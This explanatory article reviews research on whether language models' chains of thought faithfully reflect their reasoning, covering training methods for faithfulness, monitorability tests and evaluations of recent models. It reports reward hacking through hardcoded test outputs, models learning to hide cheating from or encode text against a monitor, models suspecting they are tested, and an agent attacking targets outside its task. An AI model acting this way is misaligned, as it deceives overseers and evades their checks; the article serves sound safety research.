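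OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. The March study included OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Scores then rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to an OpenAI system card cited in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. All three scores are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, so differences in length can't explain much of the rise.

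### Do OpenAI's two studies conflict?

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. This contradicts the broad claim in March that more post-training makes chains of thought harder to control, but not the result behind that claim, which came from a single 7-billion-parameter model rewarded only for mathematics. A model could lose the ability to follow instructions in its reasoning when training never requires it, and gain it when trained on a different mix of tasks. The later system-card scores can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because successive models may also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data.

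The November study also used a second proxy, *no-CoT capability*, which is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning. It matters because a monitor is most useful when the model can't do a task without writing down the steps. If it can, the plan may never appear in the text. Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes in architecture improve this ability, and so does lower perplexity in the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, perplexity is

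$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, which developers aim for in pretraining. The March study measured nothing comparable, so the findings do not conflict. But this finding is harder to deal with than the one about controllability, because a developer can change the rewards in reinforcement learning more easily than give up a better base model. Earlier OpenAI research, as Inc. Russia describes it, found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which raises costs for a company that answers millions of requests.

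Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, but they call both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still describe its method accurately when it writes. Controllability measures a model's ability to control its chain of thought, not its tendency to do so, and Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor.

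A low controllability score doesn't imply faithful reasoning either. DeepSeek R1 could hardly change its reasoning on request, scoring 0.1%, the lowest in the March study. Yet in Chen and colleagues' tests, without being asked to omit anything, it failed to mention 61% of the hints it had used. Xiong and colleagues found that training on instruction-following data can make models disclose more hints, but it might also teach them to follow instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning. To find out, researchers would need to measure disclosure and controllability in the same models during training.

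## Can models be trained to be faithful?

No program can directly check whether a text matches the computation behind an answer, so researchers who train for faithfulness have to reward something they can measure. They might reward a model when its answer depends on its written steps, when it mentions a hint, or when a reader can predict its behaviour from the text. Others keep the reward unchanged and restrict how the model learns from it.

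### Making the answer depend on the steps

Sun and colleagues summarise two early methods that reward causal dependence between the reasoning and the answer. FRODO (Paul and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prefer correct reasoning chains over counterfactual ones. FRIT (Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) intervenes on reasoning steps to see whether the answer changes, and trains the model towards chains whose steps affect the answer. In the earlier triangle example, FRIT would favour a chain if changing the third side to 14 cm changed the model's answer from 30 cm to 31 cm.

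*Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to mathematics, formal logic and planning, where fixed rules determine whether a step is correct. Its training objective also makes the answer depend strongly on the reasoning.

However, a model that silently recalculates also keeps its answer, and training it to follow the false line would make it worse at catching errors. Making a model's answer depend on its written reasoning also becomes harder as models learn to solve more problems without writing anything.

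### Rewarding disclosure

A developer can also train a model to mention what influenced it. Turpin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes their procedure. Turpin and colleagues find chains of thought in which a cue influenced the model but a monitor missed it. A language model rewrites these chains to mention the cue, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on the result. In the triangle example, the rewritten text might read "the user thinks it's B, and I'm going along with that".

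This procedure is meant to improve the monitor's recall, the share of influenced answers that it detects. Recall alone is a poor target, because it would be perfect if the model's chain of thought always reported following the hint, even though those reports would be false whenever the model had reached the answer without it.

### Rewarding text that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts's own method, counterfactual simulation training (CST), penalises false admissions as well as omissions. It rewards reasoning from which another model, the simulator, can predict what the first model would answer to a different input. In the simplest version, the original question contains a cue and the altered one doesn't. Each round of training has four stages:

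1. The model answers the question with and without the cue.
2. The simulator reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts the answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
3. If the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it to be explicit about the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
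4. The researchers train the model to make the faithful version more likely and the unfaithful one less likely.

If $r^+$ and $y^+$ are the faithful reasoning and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ the unfaithful ones, the loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -R\,\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R\,\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.4$ and a small constant $\epsilon$ for numerical stability. The weight $R$ takes account of whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a simulator that saw only the answer.

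The researchers measure success with the G-mean, $\sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$, where specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies as uninfluenced. Accuracy would be misleading because the cues reserved for testing changed the answers that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave to only 16% of the MMLU questions. A simulator that never reported influence would therefore be right 84% of the time, but its G-mean would be zero.

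CST improved monitoring of cues by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It also beat the prompting baselines, which included telling the model how the test worked and asking for more reasoning. In Hase and Potts's own comparison, CST raised the G-mean by 27 points, compared with 5 for Turpin and colleagues' method. Using rewritten chains was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

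The gain was only 2 points when the altered input was a related question, such as one with "least" in place of "most". A model can mention a cue in one sentence, but predicting its answer to a new question requires reasoning that shows more generally how it reaches answers. The small gain suggests that CST mostly teaches models to mention cues.

CST also failed to generalise to cues against an option rather than for one. A model that had learned to report its influences in general should have reported these too.

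The accuracy figures in these experiments measure the simulator's accuracy, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are correct. Hase and Potts try to keep the model's behaviour stable by including some of its answers to the altered inputs in the training data. By design, CST doesn't discourage the model from following cues. The model should still defer to the Stanford professor as often as before, but acknowledge this in its chain of thought.

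*Position* points out that a model's description of itself can become consistent with its behaviour because either the description or the behaviour changes. In the triangle example, the model could start admitting that it follows the user, or it could stop following the user. The paper also recommends combining consistency objectives with an ordinary training objective to rule out trivial solutions. For CST, one such solution would be to always choose option A, which would make the model perfectly predictable.

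### Blocking routes around the text

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* keeps the usual reward and changes how the model learns from it. The baseline is GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This can strengthen a shortcut from the prompt to the answer as easily as a route through the written reasoning. The paper tests four ways to discourage the shortcut:

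- *Update mask*: during the weight update, the answer can't attend to the prompt directly, so information has to reach it through the reasoning.
- *Gradient mask*: the answer can still attend to the prompt, but the update doesn't reinforce that connection.
- *CoT Gradient*: only token positions in the reasoning contribute directly to the weight changes.
- *FACT*: the update adds a disturbance to the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope with it.

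In the first experiment, the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 learned arithmetic from prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four interventions made the model mention them substantially more often. With most methods, overall accuracy stayed near 75%, which a model could reach by always copying the guess. CoT Gradient considerably improved accuracy on the questions with wrong guesses.

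A "mention" in this experiment means only that the reasoning contains the guessed number. When the guess is right, a model that does the calculation properly will usually write that number too. More convincing evidence comes from a test in which the researchers changed the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and compared the effects on the answer:

$$\frac{|\text{effect of the reasoning}| - |\text{effect of the prompt}|}{|\text{effect of the reasoning}| + |\text{effect of the prompt}|}$$

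Under ordinary GRPO, this measure became increasingly negative, which means the answer relied more on the prompt. With both masks and CoT Gradient, the measure stayed near or above zero.

The second experiment trained larger Gemma models to repair code and rewarded them for passing tests they could see. Nearly all solutions passed these tests, but only about 32% of the 4-billion-parameter model's solutions passed hidden tests, because the model often hardcoded the expected outputs in a lookup table. None of the interventions eliminated this form of reward hacking. The reasoning almost never revealed the lookup table under ordinary GRPO and Gradient mask, but did so much more often under the other three interventions.

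This helps a monitor that reads only the reasoning. But the researchers' main measure checks whether the reasoning contains lookup code, and anyone can find the same lookup table in the submitted program. Disclosure is more valuable when a model uses a hint, because the answer doesn't show that it did.

The third experiment is the best test of whether the training generalises. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. CoT Gradient matched ordinary GRPO in accuracy without hints, and the two models followed wrong hints about equally often. During ordinary GRPO training, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the responses that followed a hint mentioned it implicitly, and explicit mentions remained stable. The researchers did not test the masks at this scale because they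 required too much compute.

The paper also proposes three general requirements for a faithful chain of thought. If $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain and $A$ the answer, they are:

- *Sufficiency*: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- *Completeness*: once you know the chain, the prompt tells you little more about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
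- *Necessity*: changing the chain changes the answer.

A rationalisation can meet all three conditions. Suppose the user's remark makes the model write a derivation that ends in "so the answer is B", and the model then copies the B. The chain determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the last line would change the answer. Yet the text doesn't reveal why the model chose B. Blocking the shortcut forces the remark's influence to pass through the text but doesn't force the model to disclose it. The increase in disclosure is therefore an encouraging experimental result, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

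### Rewarding shared information

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. This is a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, given the prompt. They sample a group of 16 responses to each prompt. If response $i$ contains the reasoning $z_i$ and the output $o_i$, they estimate its score as

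$$\hat{I}_i = \log p(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} p(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

The score is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning in the other responses. For example, suppose there are four responses instead of 16, and the answer B has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average over all four is 0.5, so the score is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If B has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the score is ln(0.9/0.9) = 0.

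In the second case, if the user's remark makes the model answer B every time, whatever reasoning it writes, the score is zero whether or not the reasoning mentions the remark. The method therefore gives the model no direct incentive to disclose a hint that always works. It is better suited to detecting when a model writes one solution and submits another.

That mismatch is common in the experiments, which use tasks with a deliberate loophole. In one, the model writes Python code and gets the reward for passing two visible tests. In another, it solves hard math problems, but the grader also accepts any negative number. In the third, it translates theorems into Lean, and the grader checks only the syntax, so a meaningless statement can pass. The main experiments use 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and compare the new reward with two baselines. One uses only the task reward, and the other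 adds a reward for convincing a monitor that the model isn't exploiting the loophole.

Anwar and colleagues show a mathematics problem whose correct answer is 1/5. A model trained without the new reward reached 1/2 in its reasoning but submitted −50, which the grader accepted. A model trained with the reward also reached 1/2 and submitted 1/2, so its answer was wrong but matched its reasoning.

Adding the new reward to both baseline rewards kept the monitor's accuracy high. The model stopped exploiting the loophole in the Python task and never started doing so in the mathematics task. On Lean, exploitation fell but didn't disappear. On the Python and mathematics tasks, the monitor's final accuracy was close to what it reached when the model was rewarded directly for leading the monitor to the right verdict, a method that requires correct labels.

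The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely it explains the path to the answer.

| Rewards used in training | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

On mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from adding the monitor's reward, which also trained the model to fool the monitor. A text can therefore look more complete while becoming more deceptive, so these ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness.

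A model could also raise its mutual information by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, with and without a prompt that described what the grader rewarded.

| Reward and prompt | Task accuracy | Mutual information | Reasoning with at least two copies of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, standard prompt | 91.4% | 0.039 | 0.6% |
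| Mutual information, standard prompt | 81.6% | 0.051 | 3.8% |
| Mutual information, reward described | 91.3% | 0.064 | 55.1% |
| Mutual information, estimator and ways to exploit it described | 90.0% | 0.058 | 26.0% |

A model can exploit the reward by copying its answer without saying why, so the researchers are too reassuring when they conclude that current models don't seem to exploit it. Their evidence is that a judge found an explicit intention to do so in at most 1.1% of responses. Describing the reward in the prompt raised the mutual information by about as much as introducing the reward had, and the share of responses with repeated answers rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The researchers didn't run this prompt with only the task reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from exploitation.

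The effect on accuracy is also unclear. Under the standard prompt, the model trained for mutual information was about ten points less accurate than the one trained on the task. The gap disappeared when the prompt described the reward, which suggests that the reward itself may not have caused the loss.

The theory covers properties of the output, such as whether code hardcodes its expected results, but Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to properties of the model's computation. Their reward can help a monitor predict what a model will do without making the model's reasoning a better explanation of why it does so.

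### Does a gain on one measure carry over to others?

Sun and colleagues use FaithMATE, the framework mentioned earlier, to test whether training on one metric improves the others. For each question, they sample several chains of thought from a model and score them with one metric. The chain with the highest score becomes the preferred response $y_w$, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response $y_l$. They then fine-tune the model either to imitate the preferred chains or to favour them over the rejected ones with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose standard loss is

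$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how strongly the preferences count.

They used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on OpenbookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA. Four of the six metrics edit the text: early answering, added mistakes, paraphrasing and filler tokens. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares what contributes to the answer with what contributes to the reasoning. The sixth, based on the unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues, measures the share of steps that change the model's answer when the model unlearns them.

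| Trained on | Tested on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One text-editing metric | The other text-editing metrics | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One text-editing metric | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | The text-editing metrics and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

Each case is one combination of model, dataset, training method and pair of metrics. The totals combine Sun and colleagues' results for the two datasets. Random changes would produce an improvement about half the time, so 67% is modest. Training on unlearning transferred more consistently, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the more general target. They left one poorly performing configuration out of the last row, but even if all five of its cases had failed, the rate would still be 78%.

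In Sun and colleagues' results, the text-editing metrics transfer poorly to one another. They also call the relationship between unlearning and the text-based metrics asymmetric, but this is less clear, since the success rates are 83% in one direction and 85% in the other.

The results for Llama on OpenbookQA show how irregular the transfer can be. Higher scores are better except for paraphrasing, where the best score is zero because rewording should make no difference.

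| Trained on | Early answering | Added mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Added mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Early answering and filler tokens, merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

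Training on filler tokens improved early answering more than training on early answering did. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases across the models and datasets. A plausible reason for this conflict is that the other text-editing metrics reward a model for changing its answer when the text changes, while paraphrasing rewards it for keeping the same answer.

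The model in the last row combines the weight changes from two trained models. It has by far the highest scores on early answering and filler tokens, but its paraphrasing score is worse than the original model's. The merged model may have become more sensitive to any change in its chain of thought, including harmless rewording, without describing its computation any better.

Most of the gains were small. On metrics with a maximum of 1, the average gain was 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with imitation. Training didn't usually reduce accuracy. On OpenbookQA, accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 percentage points with imitation and 6.3 with DPO, and on LogiQA it barely changed.

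### Are the higher scores due to greater faithfulness?

An example from FaithMATE shows why it is hard to tell whether training makes a model more faithful. Qwen is asked how to improve health, with the supporting fact that rest is good for health, and it picks a spa trip. Before training, it writes that spa trips might not improve health much, which undermines its choice. After training, it connects the spa trip to rest. Sun and colleagues count this as better agreement between reasoning and answer, and find that such changes account for most of the gains shared by the text-editing metrics. But the model picked the spa trip both times, so it might have learned to use the supporting fact or to write a better justification.

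The metrics can't settle this because they are unreliable measures of faithfulness. On the human-labelled traces described earlier, the step-removal score tended to rate rationalised answers as more faithful than genuine ones. A metric with this flaw could select rationalisations as the preferred examples. The risk may be smaller in FaithMATE because each pair of chains answers the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions, one suspected cause of the flaw, can't determine which chain is preferred.

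Agreement between metrics doesn't solve the problem either, since two metrics can share a bias. Sun and colleagues point out that there is no gold-standard metric, and they don't claim to have validated the ones they use. Disclosure is also an incomplete measure, because a chain can omit a hint and still contribute to the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava argue. The evidence for a training method would be stronger if the method improved results on traces whose labels come from a different source, such as tasks that reveal how the model must have reached its answer.

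### When optimising the text backfires

The best-known danger of training on chains of thought is that penalising bad reasoning can stop a model from mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model passes a coding task 90% of the time when it solves it honestly and every time when it hardcodes the expected outputs. Passing earns 1 point, and a monitor deducts 0.5 points if the reasoning mentions the hardcoding. The last column adds 0.5 points when the reasoning matches the output.

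| What the model does | Task reward | With the monitor's penalty | With the penalty and a reward for matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcodes the outputs and says so | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hardcodes the outputs and describes an honest solution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Solves the task honestly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than open cheating, but concealed cheating earns the most. Training followed this pattern in Anwar and colleagues' Python task, where the model given the monitor's reward cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to hide its cheating and resumed it. Rewarding a match between reasoning and output removes the advantage of concealment, so the monitor's penalty affects the behaviour as well as the text. This works only if honest work succeeds often enough. If it succeeded only 10% of the time, it would earn 0.6 in the last column, and cheating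 would still earn more.

A common precaution is to show the monitor only the output, so that it never grades the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this isn't always enough. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a mitigation for each problem and reports that these mitigations improve the trade-off between monitorability and task performance.

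OpenAI gives two reasons why reasoning should stay informative if nobody penalises it. The model learns that it can write anything in its reasoning without being penalised, and training favours reasoning that helps it reach a rewarded answer. But Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning became misleading on the mathematics and Lean tasks even when they rewarded only task performance. Their models could write a genuine-looking solution and then exploit the loophole, so the text didn't have to help produce the answer. OpenAI's second reason is therefore strongest for tasks that a model can't complete, or cheat on, without writing out the steps.

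Another response is to avoid monitors during training. The interventions in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* use no judge, simulator or monitor, so a model can't gain a reward by writing text that fools one. The mutual-information reward doesn't need a monitor either, but it still scores the text, using the model's own probabilities. If a model invented a code that only it could read, its output would be predictable from the code and the reward would be high.

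Anwar and colleagues created a situation that encourages this. A model had to solve equations such as 32*u* + 4 = 3044 while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the new reward, a 3-billion-parameter model left out steps and did them internally, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. With the reward, the five training runs ended in different ways:

- In one, the model gave up on fooling the monitor and wrote out almost every step.
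- In three, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes that it ignored when it gave its answer.
- In one, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't decode. This run had the highest mutual information of all, but the model failed at the equations.

The last run also used a different monitor prompt, which made leaving out steps less effective. Anwar and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, calculating the score with another model's probabilities, because that model couldn't use a code it couldn't interpret.

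Whether it is safe to optimise the text depends on how the reward for the text relates to the reward for the result. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examines the three possible relationships named in its title. In the coding example, the monitor's penalty conflicts with the task reward because the model mustn't mention the behaviour that earns the most reward. A small reward for tidy formatting would usually be orthogonal to the task reward, while a reward for writing out steps that the model needs would be aligned with it.

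Anwar and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Their method worked well in the Python task, where a model could satisfy every part of the reward by writing an honest solution and explaining it accurately. It was much less reliable in the equation task, where no readable and accurate explanation could satisfy both the task reward and the reward for fooling the monitor. Before training on chains of thought, a developer can therefore check whether the model can realistically earn the full reward while being open about what it is doing. It also makes sense to keep at least one test of disclosure out of training, because a model's score on a test it was trained to pass is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

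## Do the findings hold for the largest models?

Most of the evidence comes from small models answering short questions. Nearly all the experiments that intervened on a model's internals used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Training studies mostly used models with 1 to 8 billion, although two teams also trained one with about 120 billion. Hint tests have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some of the largest open models, but most of the questions had a single letter or number as the answer.

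The largest models of late 2026 often work as agents that write code, run it, read the output and decide what to do next. Methods that examine one step at a time need much more computation on the long traces these agents produce. Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each point in a chain, so a chain of six steps takes about 300 samples and a trace of 2,000 steps would take 100,000. Deleting a step can also change which command an agent runs and therefore what it reads next, so the edited run soon differs from the original for many reasons at once. An agent that has edited twelve files also has no single answer whose probability a researcher could track.

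### What can outside researchers test?

Many methods also need access that outsiders lack. The table shows what someone can still do if they see only a model's final answers and can't inspect its weights.

| Method | What it needs | What is left without that access |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Answers with and without the hint, and the raw reasoning | Whether the hint changed the answer, but not whether the reasoning disclosed it |
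| Opposite questions | Answers | Contradictions, but not the reasoning behind them |
| Perturbation test | A way to edit the raw reasoning and let the model continue | Nothing |
| Formal check | The written steps | A check of the explanation in the final answer |
| Training for faithfulness | Weights or a fine-tuning service, and the raw reasoning | Nothing |
| Probes and patching | Weights and activations | Nothing |

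Even testers chosen by the company don't always see a model's raw reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days of testing and could see the model's chain of thought on two of them. Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. At the same reasoning effort, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test, and GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given these statements and the short testing period.

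Such suspicions also make it harder to generalise from tests to ordinary use. In a November study of six models, OpenAI found them in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it analysed, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

Raw reasoning has already helped outside investigators. Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated after a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without chain-of-thought transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026).

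In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn that showing raw reasoning to the public could pressure a company to train the text to look safe, which might make it less informative, but they make no recommendation either way. This safety argument for withholding the reasoning is much weaker for outside evaluators who work under confidentiality, because the legal and reputational risks come mainly from what the public can read.

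### Why do developers measure monitorability?

Korbak and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Like Barez and colleagues, they argue that an incomplete chain of thought can still help a monitor. They point out that faithfulness tests mostly use simple question answering and don't separate cases where a model has to write out its reasoning from cases where it merely tends to. They recommend that developers measure monitorability directly, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer whose model becomes harder to monitor during training could go back to an earlier version.

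Monitorability is also easier to test than faithfulness, because a developer can compare a monitor's prediction with what the model did, but can't compare a text with the whole computation behind it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore presents it as a "concrete alternative to faithfulness", and proposes two inexpensive measures that a language model can rate. *Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is how much of the reasoning behind the answer the text includes. A fluent rationalisation could get high ratings for both, so a developer would still need to check the ratings against the model's behaviour.

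OpenAI measures monitorability with a test suite that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025, which contains three types of test:

- *Intervention*: the testers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. For the triangle problem, it would judge whether the user's remark led the model to choose B.
- *Process*: the task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took, such as using Pythagoras' theorem.
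- *Outcome property*: the testers can reliably measure some property of the output, such as whether code exploits a flaw in its tests, and the monitor predicts it.

OpenAI runs each test with a monitor that sees only the chain of thought, one that sees only the actions and outputs, and one that sees everything. The summary score is g-mean², which Xiong and colleagues also used. In its basic form, it is recall times specificity.

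A monitorability score doesn't cover everything that matters for safety, as one of AISI's experiments with Astra shows. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often wrote that the environment might be simulated, but AISI doesn't know how far this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the experiment is much weaker evidence of danger in the real world. A monitor can report that the model wrote about a simulation, but finding out whether that thought affected its behaviour requires a test of causal relevance, which is part of faithfulness.

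### Tasks that require written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal misconduct. A model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, but this tendency could disappear with a change in training. On hard tasks, the model may need to write out its reasoning, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

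This argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect that people normally can, because models learn from human language before they learn to reason. But they acknowledge that the incriminating part of the reasoning might be short enough to stay in the activations, while the text contains only harmless steps. Some harmful actions may also require little reasoning.

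Experimental evidence supports the argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* summarises Emmons and colleagues (2025) as finding that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks, which makes models monitorable. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) provides more detailed evidence, using models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

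METR's researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, then gave it a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so guessing was impractical. A model that answered correctly must therefore have used the clue. The researchers wrote 131 clues, some of them plain statements and others small puzzles. For each clue, they estimated the probability that the model would find the solution without written reasoning. They called a clue *trivial* if that probability was at least 99%, and counted it as requiring a chain of thought if the probability was at most 1%.

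Every model METR tested could easily use the professor's opinion, the metadata and the grading code from Anthropic's hint tests. The models could use these hints without writing anything about them, which helps explain the low disclosure rates in Anthropic's tests.

The results depend heavily on what counts as faithful. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 because of a dream, then added 7 and answered 23. This is unfaithful under METR's strict definition because the model doesn't admit to using a clue, but faithful under its relaxed definition because the text contains every major step from the clue to the answer. METR found only three traces that plausibly failed the relaxed definition, out of 21,272 with clues that required a chain of thought. Models were not reliably faithful under the strict definition, even with complex clues.

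Part of this result is unsurprising given how the clues were selected, since a model that can't decode a clue without writing has to write something. The steps were also nearly always readable, which the selection didn't guarantee. The experiment doesn't show that models are honest about where their answers come from.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, without showing o3 the clue or the original prompt. It caught 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. With trivial clues, it still caught 99% on average. The task may have been unusually easy, though, because a careful reader can see the jump when a model fails at a problem beyond its ability and then produces the right answer. By contrast, a model that follows a hint on a multiple-choice question can often write a plausible derivation of the suggested option.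 METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

Even a detector this accurate would produce many false alarms if misconduct were rare. If 1 in 1,000 traces involved misconduct, then among 100,000 traces the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 3,800 of the others. Only about 1 flag in 39 would be correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the response to a flag is easy, such as having the model try again, but not if a person must investigate each one.

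### What changed with GPT-6 Astra?

Models can do more and more without written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, the model could still do far more tasks than its predecessors. AISI's results suggest that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A clue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a chain of thought to use in 2025 might therefore be trivial for Astra, so METR's findings need to be tested again on newer models.

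In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But that September, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra that the new model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI notes that much of its evidence comes from adversarial tests, in which it instructs the model to evade a monitor. But the standard tests gave Astra no such instruction. In those tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, as did a monitor that saw everything. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra.

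Most of the drop came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. In several environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of similar length. But a company monitoring its model has to work with whatever the model writes at the chosen reasoning setting, so comparing models at the same setting is closer to what the company will experience. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

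Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol in two environments, even when it wrote as much. One involved destructive actions, and the other involved health questions in which a patient offered an opinion. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought justified them with reasons that appeared unrelated to that information. This is essentially what Turpin and colleagues found in 2023, so at least that finding holds for one of the largest models. But Astra's final answers to the health questions cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that didn't read those answers would have missed some of the disclosure.

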